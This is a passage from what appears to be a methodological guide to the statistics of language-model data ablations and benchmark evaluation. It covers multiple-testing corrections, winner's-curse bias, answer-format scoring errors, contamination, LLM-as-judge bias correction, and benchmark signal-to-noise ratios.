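| Keep longest answers | 41.0 | 1.2 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.039 |
| Check by a GPT model | 40.7 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Remove non-English answers | 40.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Seven differences have p < 0.05 without correction. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all seven, while Holm keeps five. The choice between them depends on how serious a mistake would be. A team looking for filters worth a second test can tolerate a few false positives, but a paper that makes a claim about each row needs Holm's stricter guarantee. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in language models, reports both and bases its main claims on Benjamini–Hochberg. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*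 (Arawjo, 2026) warns that a correction such as Bonferroni can be too strict when the comparisons share test items.

No correction can fix p-values calculated from a standard error that is too small. If the noise in each score is really 1.1 points, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 1.6 points instead of 0.6. The p-value for the FastText classifier then rises to 0.11, and only the harm from removing long paragraphs remains significant.

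The correction also has to cover tests that the authors ran but did not report. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours. It corrects for all 36 possible pairs, because the ranking depends on all of them. With this correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant.

### Why the result for answer filters is informative

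Guha and colleagues concluded that no answer filter gave a significant gain, and they trained on all the answers. They tried eight filters for code and seven each for mathematics and science. Because of selection bias, a search like this will often turn up an apparent winner even if no filter helps. With noise of 1.1 points, the best of eight filters with no effect should beat the average one by about 1.6 points. Yet only one of the 22 filters beat the unfiltered data, and it did so by 0.1 points.

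The unfiltered arm had 63,200 examples and the filtered arms had half as many, so this comparison includes the benefit of more data. It is useful to a team deciding whether to discard half its answers. The random filter is a better baseline for measuring how well a filter chooses answers, and ten of the 22 filters beat it. The FastText filter scored 2.5 points higher than random on code, 0.9 lower on mathematics and 0.3 higher on science. These results make a large, general benefit from filtering answers unlikely, but they don't rule out a one-point gain from a particular filter.

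### Estimating the winner's real gain

To remove the luck of training, the team can retrain the winner with new seeds. After ten single runs, it might train the winner and the baseline three more times each and report only the new runs. Averaging the original winning run with the three new ones would keep a quarter of its bias. Repeating the whole search does not remove the bias. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe a program that tries 15 data recipes and returns the highest-scoring one. They ran the search three times for one model, and where they had several searches they reported the median result. Each result was the best of 15, so the median keeps the bias, which would be about 1.7 standard deviations of the noise if all the recipes were equally good.

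Retraining with new seeds does not remove luck with the questions, because the retrained models are scored on the same ones. Hu and Tang measured how large this part of the bias can become. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The study varied instructions rather than training data, but a team that tests many data recipes on one small benchmark runs the same risk.

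Testing on questions that the team has not used for any choice gives an unbiased estimate of the gain. In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing the first and last instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still typically off by 5.7 points, so a held-out test also needs enough questions to keep this error small.

The held-out benchmarks in OpenThoughts support its final recipe. The finished model, trained on 1.2 million examples, beat DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size, by an average of 12.7 points on the eight benchmarks that had guided the choices and 12.0 points on the four held-out benchmarks. This comparison tests the whole recipe, including the amount of data, so it doesn't show which of the individual choices were right. Held-out benchmarks also stop being unbiased if the team looks at the results, changes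 the recipe and tests again, because the benchmarks are then part of the selection.

Registering a prediction stops a team from choosing its comparison after seeing the results. Before training anything, the team writes down the component, the benchmark, the rule for picking a checkpoint and the number of seeds. A single registered comparison needs no correction for multiple tests, however many exploratory results appear beside it. The Greek team's prediction about data selection failed, and it would have been easy to forget if the team had not registered it. Hu and Tang also registered their main study. Their earlier three-seed runs had suggested that, on one task, selecting on 16 questions could leave a model with worse instructions than it started with. The registered study used eight seeds. The average loss was 0.6 ± 0.7 points, and only four of the eight runs lost anything.

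If the team can't do any new runs, it can shrink its estimates towards the average of all the variants. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of choosing the best treatment in an experiment, describe the usual formula:

shrunken score = average + α × (score − average)

Here α is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. The 14 filters for coding questions in OpenThoughts averaged 39.9, with a variance of 2.80. If the noise variance is 1.1² = 1.21, the true values have a variance of about 1.59, and α is 1.59/2.80 = 0.57. The winner's score of 43.0 then shrinks to 39.9 + 0.57 × 3.1, or 41.6. If the noise were instead the reported standard error of about 0.5, the score would shrink only to 42.7.

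Shrinking needs a good estimate of the noise and enough variants to estimate their true spread. It also can't correct an error that all the variants share. In Hu and Tang's experiments, it removed most of the average overstatement across 151 runs, but the estimates for individual settings still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high.

### Choosing a recipe without proving each step

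A team building a model could reply that it only has to choose a good recipe, not prove that each choice was right. Berman and colleagues' analysis supports this. They separate the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. In their simulations, picking the highest observed average kept regret lowest. Suppose one of two recipes is truly 0.5 points better, and each score has noise of 1.0 point. Picking the higher score gives the wrong recipe 36% of the time, but the average regret is only 0.2 points. The winner's score is too high by 0.5 points on average.

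Requiring statistical significance at every step can make the final result worse. Hu and Tang compared keeping every rewrite that scored better with keeping only those that passed a McNemar test at the 5% level. With 16 questions, the stricter rule led to a final score on a question-classification task that was 7.4 points lower for a small model and 12.3 points lower for a larger one, because it rejected most of the real improvements.

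The argument is weaker when the new option costs more than the old one. If the synthetic dialogues are expensive to produce, the team needs to know how much they improve the score, and the winning score overstates that gain. When two options have similar scores and costs, the team can decide on other grounds. For mathematics, Guha and colleagues chose 16 answers per question, which scored 40.1, over one answer per question, which scored 41.7, because using 16 let them build a larger dataset from the same questions.

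The reply also applies only to the finished recipe. The final model's held-out scores are evidence for OpenThoughts as a whole, but someone who wants to borrow only its question filter for code has to rely on a 3.3-point gain between two single runs, one of which was the best of 14.

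## Repeatable gains that come from the way answers are scored

If a scoring method favours one arm, it does so every time, so more runs and new questions guard against luck but not against this bias.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the reasoning-only models outscored those with a second training phase, but this lead may come partly from how answers were scored. The test prompts asked for the answer on a final line with fixed wording, and the two-phase models left that line out on 33% to 40% of questions. The reasoning-only models, apart from the low-scoring seed, left it out on 2% to 12%. The Greek team concludes that part of the apparent loss of reasoning came from models that still reasoned but no longer answered in the requested form.

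The gap in the running example is only eight questions. The dialogues could produce the whole gain by teaching the model to finish eight more answers in the form that the marking program expects. That gain would recur with every seed and would be useful to anyone who needs answers in that form, but it would not show that the dialogues improve reasoning.

### Answers that the scorer misreads

A marking program has to find the answer in a longer text. The Greek team's first program took the last option that the response mentioned. If a model chose B and then explained why D was wrong, the program recorded D. On one set of questions, this rule gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points, which disappeared when the program read the requested final line first. The program also read 17.500, the Greek form of seventeen thousand five hundred, as 17.5. This affected only five of 1,100 answers,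 but five questions would make up most of the gap in the running example.

Another false result was apparent forgetting. All 12 fine-tuned arms did worse than the original model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the team asked the same models the same 300 questions but required a single-letter answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Since only the form of the answer changed, this control shows that the models had not lost the knowledge. It can't show whether the original loss came from misread answers or from mistakes in longer reasoning, because a one-letter answer removes both. The control also doesn't suit every test. On the logic questions, the original model scored 29.6% with one-letter answers, below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because it needed to write out the steps.

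For a time, the team also mistook a difference in question difficulty for weaker reasoning in Greek. The model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones, but the English set contained an easier mix of questions. When the team kept the questions and the answer language the same and changed only the reasoning language, the model scored 1.4 points higher when reasoning in Greek, a difference well within the noise.

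### Scoring only the correctly formatted answers

An obvious remedy for format failures is to leave them out. These are the Greek study's results on mathematics for the original Qwen model and the fine-tuned version that the team released:

| | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without the requested line | 3.3% | 18.2% |
| Score on all answers | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| Score on correctly formatted answers | 96.0 | 95.8 |

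The gap shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.2. But the two scores in the last row come from different sets of questions, because which questions were dropped depended on each model's behaviour. If the fine-tuned model tends to break the answer format on hard questions, the remaining questions are easier and its score is inflated.

The fine-tuned model formatted 81.8% of its answers correctly, and 95.8% of those were right, so about 78% of all its answers were both correctly formatted and right. Its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 78%, if every badly formatted answer was wrong, to 97%, if every one was right. The original model's range is 93% to 96%. The fine-tuned model could therefore be anywhere from 18 points worse than the original to 4 points better.

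In the team's work on OpenAI's model, the score on correctly formatted answers was a poor guide to how well the model did once it followed the format more often, both on commonsense questions and on mathematics. One fine-tuned version left out the requested line on 83.5% of commonsense questions. It scored 53.7 on all its answers and 60.2 on the correctly formatted ones. The team retrained it with added examples that ended in the right way, which made up 2% of the mixture. The share of missing lines fell to 25.7%, but the overall score barely changed, at 53.3. On mathematics, the same fix raised the overall score from 74.6 to 78.6, still far below the 92.2 that the earlier version had scored on correctly formatted answers. These are single runs, so differences of a few points could be noise.

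Adding the same format examples to both arms is therefore a safer control than discarding answers. A team that can't retrain can report each arm's share of badly formatted answers beside its score, so that readers can calculate the range.

### Answers cut off by a length limit

Testers usually limit the number of tokens a model may write. In the Greek study, a limit of 1,536 tokens cut off the original Qwen model on 670 of 1,000 questions, and it scored 20.8. It scored 77.2 when the limit was 4,096. Fine-tuned versions that reasoned in about 150 words would have fitted within either limit, so the lower one would have produced an apparent gain of roughly 50 points from fine-tuning.

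The same limit can also be tighter for one arm than for another. Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models the team tested, so a model reasoning in Greek has room for less than half as many words. Researchers can remove this effect by raising the limit until nearly every answer in both arms finishes, and they can report the share that doesn't.

### Published gains under one common setup

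Papers often compare a new model's score with a rival's score from another paper, which may have used a different length limit, prompt or marking program. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices change scores on mathematics tests. They tested nine models, six with 1.5 billion weights and three with seven billion, on the competition tests AIME'24 (30 questions) and AMC'23 (40 questions) and on MATH500.

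Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran each test 20 times per model with different evaluation seeds, which change the sampled answers but not the trained model. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23, or about five questions on each test. They describe the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the score on 30 independently answered questions can't have a true standard deviation above 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably differences between the best and worst runs. In the paper's later results, models that scored above 10% on AIME'24 had standard deviations between 1.7 and 8.9 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

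They then changed one part of the setup at a time:

- **Decoding settings.** Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but more variation between runs. Changing top-p, which sets how many unlikely words the model may choose from, moved them by up to 8 points.
- **Prompts.** Models fine-tuned to follow instructions did best with a mathematics prompt in the chat format they had learned in training, and worse with the bare question.
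- **Testing software.** Two programs gave the same score of 26.6 for one model on AIME'24, but 22.2 and 17.7 for another. These were averages of only three runs.
- **Hardware.** The same model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

The hardware result is weaker than it looks. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, an average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.9. The gap between the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically be 4.4 points by chance, and would exceed 7.3 points one time in 20. Small rounding differences on new hardware may mostly have the same effect as sampling the answers again, rather than making a model consistently better or worse.

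Hochlehnert and colleagues next retested published models with the same software, hardware and marking rules. They used ten evaluation seeds on AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23, and three on the other benchmarks. They chose decoding settings separately for each model, which stops one setting from favouring a particular model but can inflate scores if the choice uses the test questions. These are some of the averages, with each starting model above the models trained from it:

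| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B** (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5 Math 7B** (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B Instruct** (starting model) | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
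| OpenThinker | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |
| OpenThinker2 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 |

Most of the gains from reinforcement learning on R1-Distill disappeared in the common setup. The Open-RS paper had reported improvements of 10% to 15% on several tests, but none was statistically significant when re-evaluated. Only DeepScaleR was judged a robust improvement on this starting model. Reinforcement learning did improve Qwen models that had no instruction training, but usually by less than Qwen's own instruction training did. Supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, which OpenThinker used, gave the most dependable gains.

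The paper attributes smaller gains on the newer AIME'25 to overfitting to the older AIME'24. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 and 4.7 on AIME'25, but sampling noise could explain the 2.9-point difference, which is about one standard error even when no other noise is counted. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25, which is much harder to explain by sampling noise. But AIME'25 was also harder for LIMR's starting model, so there may have been fewer questions it could learn to answer.

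Comparing OpenThinker2 with OpenThinker is closer to a data ablation, because the two models differ mainly in their training data. OpenThinker2 scored much higher on both AIME tests but 6.7 points lower on MATH500, and it did worse on two other benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that its builders had fitted the data to the benchmarks they reported. A change in answer format could also have contributed.

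The common setup removes differences in testing between papers. It doesn't measure training noise, because there is only one released model per method.

### Familiarity with the kind of test

Even under identical testing conditions, one model may have had more practice with that kind of test. For example, its developer might have trained it on multiple-choice questions from other sources, or chosen the training data by how well it raises benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, which is different from training on the test questions. They treat the practice as legitimate, but it makes scores hard to compare.

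They collected 56 models that had not gone through a separate fine-tuning stage, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. To allow for differences in computing, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is pretraining compute, and c is the amount at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

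The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the extra training. Choosing the best learning rate for the newer models did not restore their lead.

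To check the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a similar lead by fine-tuning older models on the task data. The fine-tuned models beat their original versions by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data cut each lead to 0.6 points.

They also changed the form of the questions. In one form of the science test ARC and the commonsense test HellaSwag, the model sees no list of options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and takes the most probable. Newer and older models did about equally well in this form. When the researchers added lettered options to the same questions, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, the newer models' lead almost vanished when the researchers removed the lettered options. If newer models had simply memorised the questions or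 known more facts, they should have led in both forms.

The GSM8K result is more ambiguous, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the form of the test. The older models may have caught up by gaining mathematical ability that the newer ones already had. The result still shows that ordinary task data can supply whatever gave the newer models their lead, but it doesn't separate familiarity with the test from mathematical ability as clearly as changing the question form does.

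### Giving both arms the same preparation

The same idea leads to a control for a data component. Suppose an arm's score is the sum of its ability a and a contribution f from familiarity with the test. With 1 for the full mixture and 0 for the mixture without dialogues, the measured gain is

(a₁ − a₀) + (f₁ − f₀)

The team can fine-tune both models further on the same examples, which use the benchmark's format but come from other sources. If this training is long enough to make both models equally familiar with the test, f₁ − f₀ is close to zero and the remaining gain is a₁ − a₀. If the gain falls from 1.6 points to about zero, it probably came from familiarity, but if it stays near 1.6, it needs another explanation, such as the claimed ability.

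The preparation should teach the form of the test without teaching the ability under study, or the weaker arm may catch up by learning that ability from the preparation. It should also be short enough that neither model forgets what the dialogues taught it. It doesn't have to match the benchmark exactly. The multiple-choice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for MMLU also removed most of the newer models' lead on ARC and HellaSwag. For the dialogues, the team could use easy multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects.

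The team can find out whether a gain remains by comparing only the prepared arms, which takes the same seven or eight runs per arm as before. Showing that preparation changed the gain requires comparing two gains, and therefore four average scores. With a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, reliably detecting a fall in the gain from 1.6 to 0.2 points would take about 16 runs per arm. Fewer may be enough if each prepared model continues from an unprepared one, because the two then share some training noise.

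Some benchmarks have no suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) prepares models with a single example from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning on the remaining test questions. This brought model rankings on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MathQA into closer agreement, as training on separate task data had done in earlier work. The preparation uses the same questions as the final test, so a team trying it would need to keep a separate set that neither arm has practised on, to check that any gain extends to new questions.

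### Overlap with the test questions

If the training data contains the test questions, the model can memorize the answers. This is called contamination, and it matters most in an ablation when the questions are in the component that the team removes. Suppose 20 of the 500 test questions also appear in the synthetic dialogues. The full-mixture model gets all 20 right, and the model trained without the dialogues gets 12. Both get 340 of the remaining 480 right, so the entire gap comes from 4% of the questions.

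In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 175 of 450 logic questions (38.9%) shared a run of 13 consecutive words with the training data. The team had drawn both from the same collection, which they had assumed was for testing only. Removing these questions changed each arm's score by between 0.7 and 22.2 points, so the overlap could have changed the arms' ranking.

Leaving out contaminated questions is safer than leaving out badly formatted answers, because the team can identify contaminated questions without looking at either model's answers and remove the same ones for both models. The remaining questions may still be easier or harder than those removed. Deleting the training examples that overlap with the test questions and retraining both models is a more direct control.

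A search for matching words misses paraphrases and translations. It also misses a shared style. The Greek team had a commercial language model translate mathematics problems for its benchmark, and the same model had written some of the training examples. A set of 250 human translations exposed the problem:

| Model | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6 | 90.7 |
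| Fine-tuned on a subset of the reasoning data | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all the reasoning data | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tuned in two phases | 87.6 | 90.4 |

The original model did 4.9 points worse on the machine translations, while the fine-tuned models did 1.1 to 2.8 points better. The two columns contain different problems, so a difference in difficulty could shift all four models' scores, but it would not easily explain why only the original model did worse. More likely, fine-tuning had adapted the other models to the translator's style of Greek. The team with the synthetic dialogues would face the same risk if one language model had written both the dialogues and the test questions. The team could check for this by including some questions written by people.

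### A language model as judge

Answers such as advice or summaries have no single correct form for a program to check, so researchers often ask another language model to score them. If this judge makes errors, the measured gain is

true gain + (average error on arm 1 − average error on arm 0)

Scoring errors cancel out in the comparison if they affect both arms equally. But a judge that gives longer answers higher scores will favor the arm that writes more. Testing on more questions makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

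Arawjo gives an example with constructed data, in which instructions to write plainly improve a model's feedback by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but also make it shorter. Because the simulated judge favours longer feedback, it scores the plainer version 0.08 points lower on 60 test cases, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so a real improvement looks like no effect. A preference for length can also produce an apparent gain where there is none.

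Researchers usually check a judge by comparing some of its scores with human scores and reporting how well the two agree. Agreement in the length example was high, at 0.83, where 1 is perfect. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and the false alarm rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with little random error produces precise averages, so even a slight bias towards one arm becomes statistically significant.

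The same thing happened with real judges. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics, and their scores did not clearly differ by topic (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six language models from different providers. In a sample, this panel's agreement with the raters was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial. Yet across all the essays, the panel's scores appeared to differ strongly by topic (p = 0.0002), mainly because it overrated essays on one of them.

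Human scores for a random sample of the answers can correct such a bias. The method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the gain as

judge's gain on all questions + (human gain − judge's gain) on the sample

Suppose a judge scores the full-mixture model 0.30 points higher on a ten-point scale, averaged over 500 questions. People also score a random 50 of those questions, and on these the gain is 0.35 by the judge's scores but 0.05 by the human scores. The corrected gain is 0.30 + (0.05 − 0.35), or zero. Arawjo's software library, evalstats, also gives less weight to a judge whose scores agree poorly with human scores, and includes the uncertainty from the small human sample in the interval. In the length example, 15 human-scored cases per version were enough to change the estimate from −0.08 to 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. For the essays, 30 human scores per topic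 raised the p-value to 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays, the corrected test gave a false alarm 5% of the time.

The correction also shows how little information a judge may add. If people score n of N answers and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs, the combined data are worth about

n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

human-scored answers. The appropriate correlation depends on the statistical test. With 50 human scores, 500 judged answers and ρ² = 0.4, the result is 50/0.64, or 78. The team would have about as much evidence as 78 human-scored questions provide, not 500. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from about ρ² = 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2.

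For a paired comparison, people need to score both arms' answers to the same randomly chosen questions. Arawjo recommends at least 30 scores per arm and treats 15 as the minimum. If the team adjusts the judge's instructions, it should use other answers to do so, because a judge tuned on the sample will appear more accurate there than elsewhere. The method treats the human scores as correct, so if the raters also prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the corrected gain will still reflect that preference.

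## Which benchmarks can show a gain, and whether it holds for other models

The team that used synthetic dialogues fine-tuned one base model, the pretrained model that both arms start from, and tested the results on one benchmark. Another benchmark might have shown the gain more clearly or not at all. With another base model, the dialogues might have made no difference.

### Signal, noise and their ratio

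A benchmark helps a team choose between data recipes if the recipes' scores lie far apart compared with how much any one model's score fluctuates. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measure this with three formulas:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one run's last checkpoints / mean score of those checkpoints

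signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal comes from the final scores of several models trained with similar amounts of compute. The noise comes from the scores of copies of one model saved near the end of its training. Dividing by the mean makes benchmarks with different scales comparable.

Other papers use the same term differently. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on models for Portuguese, divides a benchmark's mean score by its standard deviation. Under that definition, a test on which models average 80 with a standard deviation of 1 has a ratio of 80, although it can't be used to distinguish between the models.

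Heineman and colleagues evaluated 465 models of 14 sizes on 30 benchmarks (their abstract gives 375 models). Of these, 225 are from the DataDecide project, with nine sizes for each of 25 pretraining datasets. Another 120 are checkpoints from the ends of four long training runs, so the 465 models do not represent 465 separate runs.

They used the DataDecide models to test whether the signal-to-noise ratio is useful. For each of the 300 possible pairs of text collections, they checked whether the small models ranked the pair in the same order as models with about a billion weights. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs ranked in the same order, and guessing would give 50%. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, which accounts for about 63% of the variation. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy. The team chose its measure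 of signal from about 20 candidates because it predicted best, but the runner-up did almost as well, so this choice probably inflates the correlation only slightly.

### Why a smaller benchmark can be more useful

Suppose benchmark A has 10,000 questions and benchmark B has 1,000. On A, a team's recipes score between 50 and 51, and scores across the checkpoints of one run have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On B, the recipes score between 40 and 52, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. B is three times as noisy, but its signal-to-noise ratio is about 12/1.5 = 8, against 1/0.5 = 2 for A.

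If two recipes lie a quarter of the range apart on each benchmark, the gap between them is 0.25 points on A and 3 points on B. The difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.7 points on A (0.5 × √2) and 2.1 points on B. The better recipe therefore gets the higher score 64% of the time on A and 92% of the time on B.

Heineman and colleagues found that a random 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test, gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has over ten times as many questions. Just 300 ARC Easy questions gave less noise than the full AutoBencher set, about 30,000 questions written by a language model.

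The ratio leaves out question-sampling noise because every checkpoint answers the same questions. A short test can therefore rank recipes consistently without showing that the ranking would hold on new questions. Very short tests can also fail to separate models with similar scores, which an ablation usually needs to do. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small subsets can fail at this even when they reproduce a full benchmark's overall ranking well.

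A benchmark can also have a high signal for an irrelevant reason. If some recipes teach the requested answer format and others don't, their scores will differ widely on any test with a strict automatic grader. The spread also depends on which recipes the team includes. Two arms that differ in one component will usually score much closer together than models trained on 25 separate collections of text, so a team planning an ablation should calculate the signal from similar arms it has already trained.

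The ratio changes with model size too. These are some of the values for the OLMo 2 models, an earlier family from the Allen Institute:

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
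| Minerva MATH 500 (harder mathematics) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Average of the knowledge tests | 17.7 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.0 |

SocialIQA separates small models better than large ones, while the harder mathematics test is almost useless for the smallest model. The table's signal comes from at least eight published models per size. These differ in much more than their data, so an ablation would probably have lower signal-to-noise ratios. The table still shows where a benchmark stops being informative.

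### Three ways to raise the ratio

The MMLU score is an average over 57 subjects. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the best 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Keeping six of AutoBencher's subtasks raised it by 5 points. Some of this gain may be selection bias. According to their summary, they calculated the ratios on billion-weight models, the same size as the models whose order they were trying to predict. They also looked at subsets of every size before choosing 16.

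They suggest that a low ratio may reveal badly made questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions have errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would put about seven there, so this is weak evidence. Dropping noisy subjects also changes what the benchmark measures, which matters if the model's users need those subjects.

Averaging scores from a model's last few checkpoints, instead of scoring only the final one, helped less. It raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%, or about seven more pairs out of 300. On the 16 individual knowledge tests in the main table, decision accuracy rose on ten and fell on five, never by more than 1.6 points.

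The largest improvements came from replacing right-or-wrong marks with a continuous score, bits per byte. This is the negative logarithm (base 2) of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Suppose the correct answer is two bytes long and the model gives it a probability of 1/16. The score is 4/2 = 2 bits per byte. If another recipe raises the probability to 1/8, the score improves to 1.5, even if both models still answer wrongly and get no marks. In the table below, the ratios are for billion-weight models. The decision accuracies show how often models with 150 million weights ranked a pair of text collections in the same order as billion-weight models did:

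| Benchmark | Ratio with usual score | Ratio with bits per byte | Decision accuracy with usual score | Decision accuracy with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 60% | 62% |

Small models can hardly solve the mathematics problems, so their usual scores rank the recipes about as well as chance. Bits per byte gave higher decision accuracy than the usual scores on 90% of the benchmarks. SQuAD is an exception because its ratio is high with either score, yet small models predict the order of larger ones poorly. The ratio is for billion-weight models, so the test may separate small models less well. Small and large models may also do best with different recipes. The ranking of small models can also depend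 on the learning rate, as the DCLM comparison showed.

A team fine-tuning a model should be more careful with continuous scores than these results suggest. Decision accuracy here compares bits per byte between small and large models, so it doesn't show that the recipe with the better score will answer more questions correctly. The models were also pretrained only, with no fine-tuning. Synthetic dialogues could teach a model to word correct answers differently from the reference answers, which would lower the probability of the reference wording and make a good model look worse. Ordinary accuracy also becomes more useful once models can do the task. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares ways of testing base models and reports that accuracy's win rate against other metrics rose from 6% for models with two billion weights to 37% for larger ones, a change it calls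 suggestive.

### When checkpoints can stand in for repeated runs

Measuring noise from checkpoints takes no extra training. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this noise reflects the noise between full runs by training 20 models with one billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints also tended to have noisier runs, with an R² across benchmarks of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

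These correlations justify using checkpoints to decide which benchmarks are noisier, but not using the spread of checkpoints as an error bar for a recipe, because two quantities can be perfectly correlated even when one is three times the other. Suppose separate runs of a recipe vary with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and checkpoints within each run vary around that run's level with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A team that looks only at checkpoints would calculate a standard error of 0.3 × √2, or 0.4 points, for the gap between two runs, and the 1.6-point gain from the dialogues would look like almost four standard errors. The true standard error is √2 × √(1.0² + 0.3²), or 1.5 points.

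Fine-tuning makes the substitution even riskier. Many teams lower the learning rate towards zero by the end of a run, so the last few checkpoints are nearly the same model. In a short run, scores may also still be rising, so the spread across checkpoints includes real improvement. In the Greek model's bad run, for example, the model tended to leave out the answer line. If the later checkpoints all did this, their scores would have been close together but 7 points too low.

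### Averaging several benchmarks

Most ablation tables report an average over benchmarks, which can conceal opposite effects. If a component raises the coding score by 6 points and lowers the mathematics score by 6, the average stays the same. Models' strengths differ enough across subjects for this to matter. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs swap rank between science questions and questions on art and sports. A single benchmark's score is often an average over topics too. When *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) removed questions from overrepresented topics, overall scores shifted substantially on benchmarks where models' performance was uneven across topics.

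Most of the variation in an average can also come from one volatile test. Suppose nine benchmarks each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, and a tenth, a competition with 30 problems, has a standard deviation of 6 points. If their noise is independent, the average of all ten has a standard deviation of √(9 × 0.5² + 6²)/10, or 0.62 points, and the competition contributes 94% of the variance. The average of the other nine has a standard deviation of 0.17 points.

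The knowledge average in the OLMo 2 table seems to have a similar problem. For the largest model, each of the 18 knowledge tests listed has noise of 0.021 or less, but the group average has noise of 0.056. An average can't be proportionally noisier than its noisiest test, so either a test is missing from the list or some checkpoints are missing results. When an average has a low signal-to-noise ratio, Heineman and colleagues recommend comparing models on individual tests with high ratios.

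The number of tests per subject matters as well. With eight mathematics benchmarks, one for coding and one for safety, a plain average is 80% mathematics. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) avoids this by averaging in two steps:

overall score = (1/C) × sum over categories of (sum of the scores in the category / number of tests in it)

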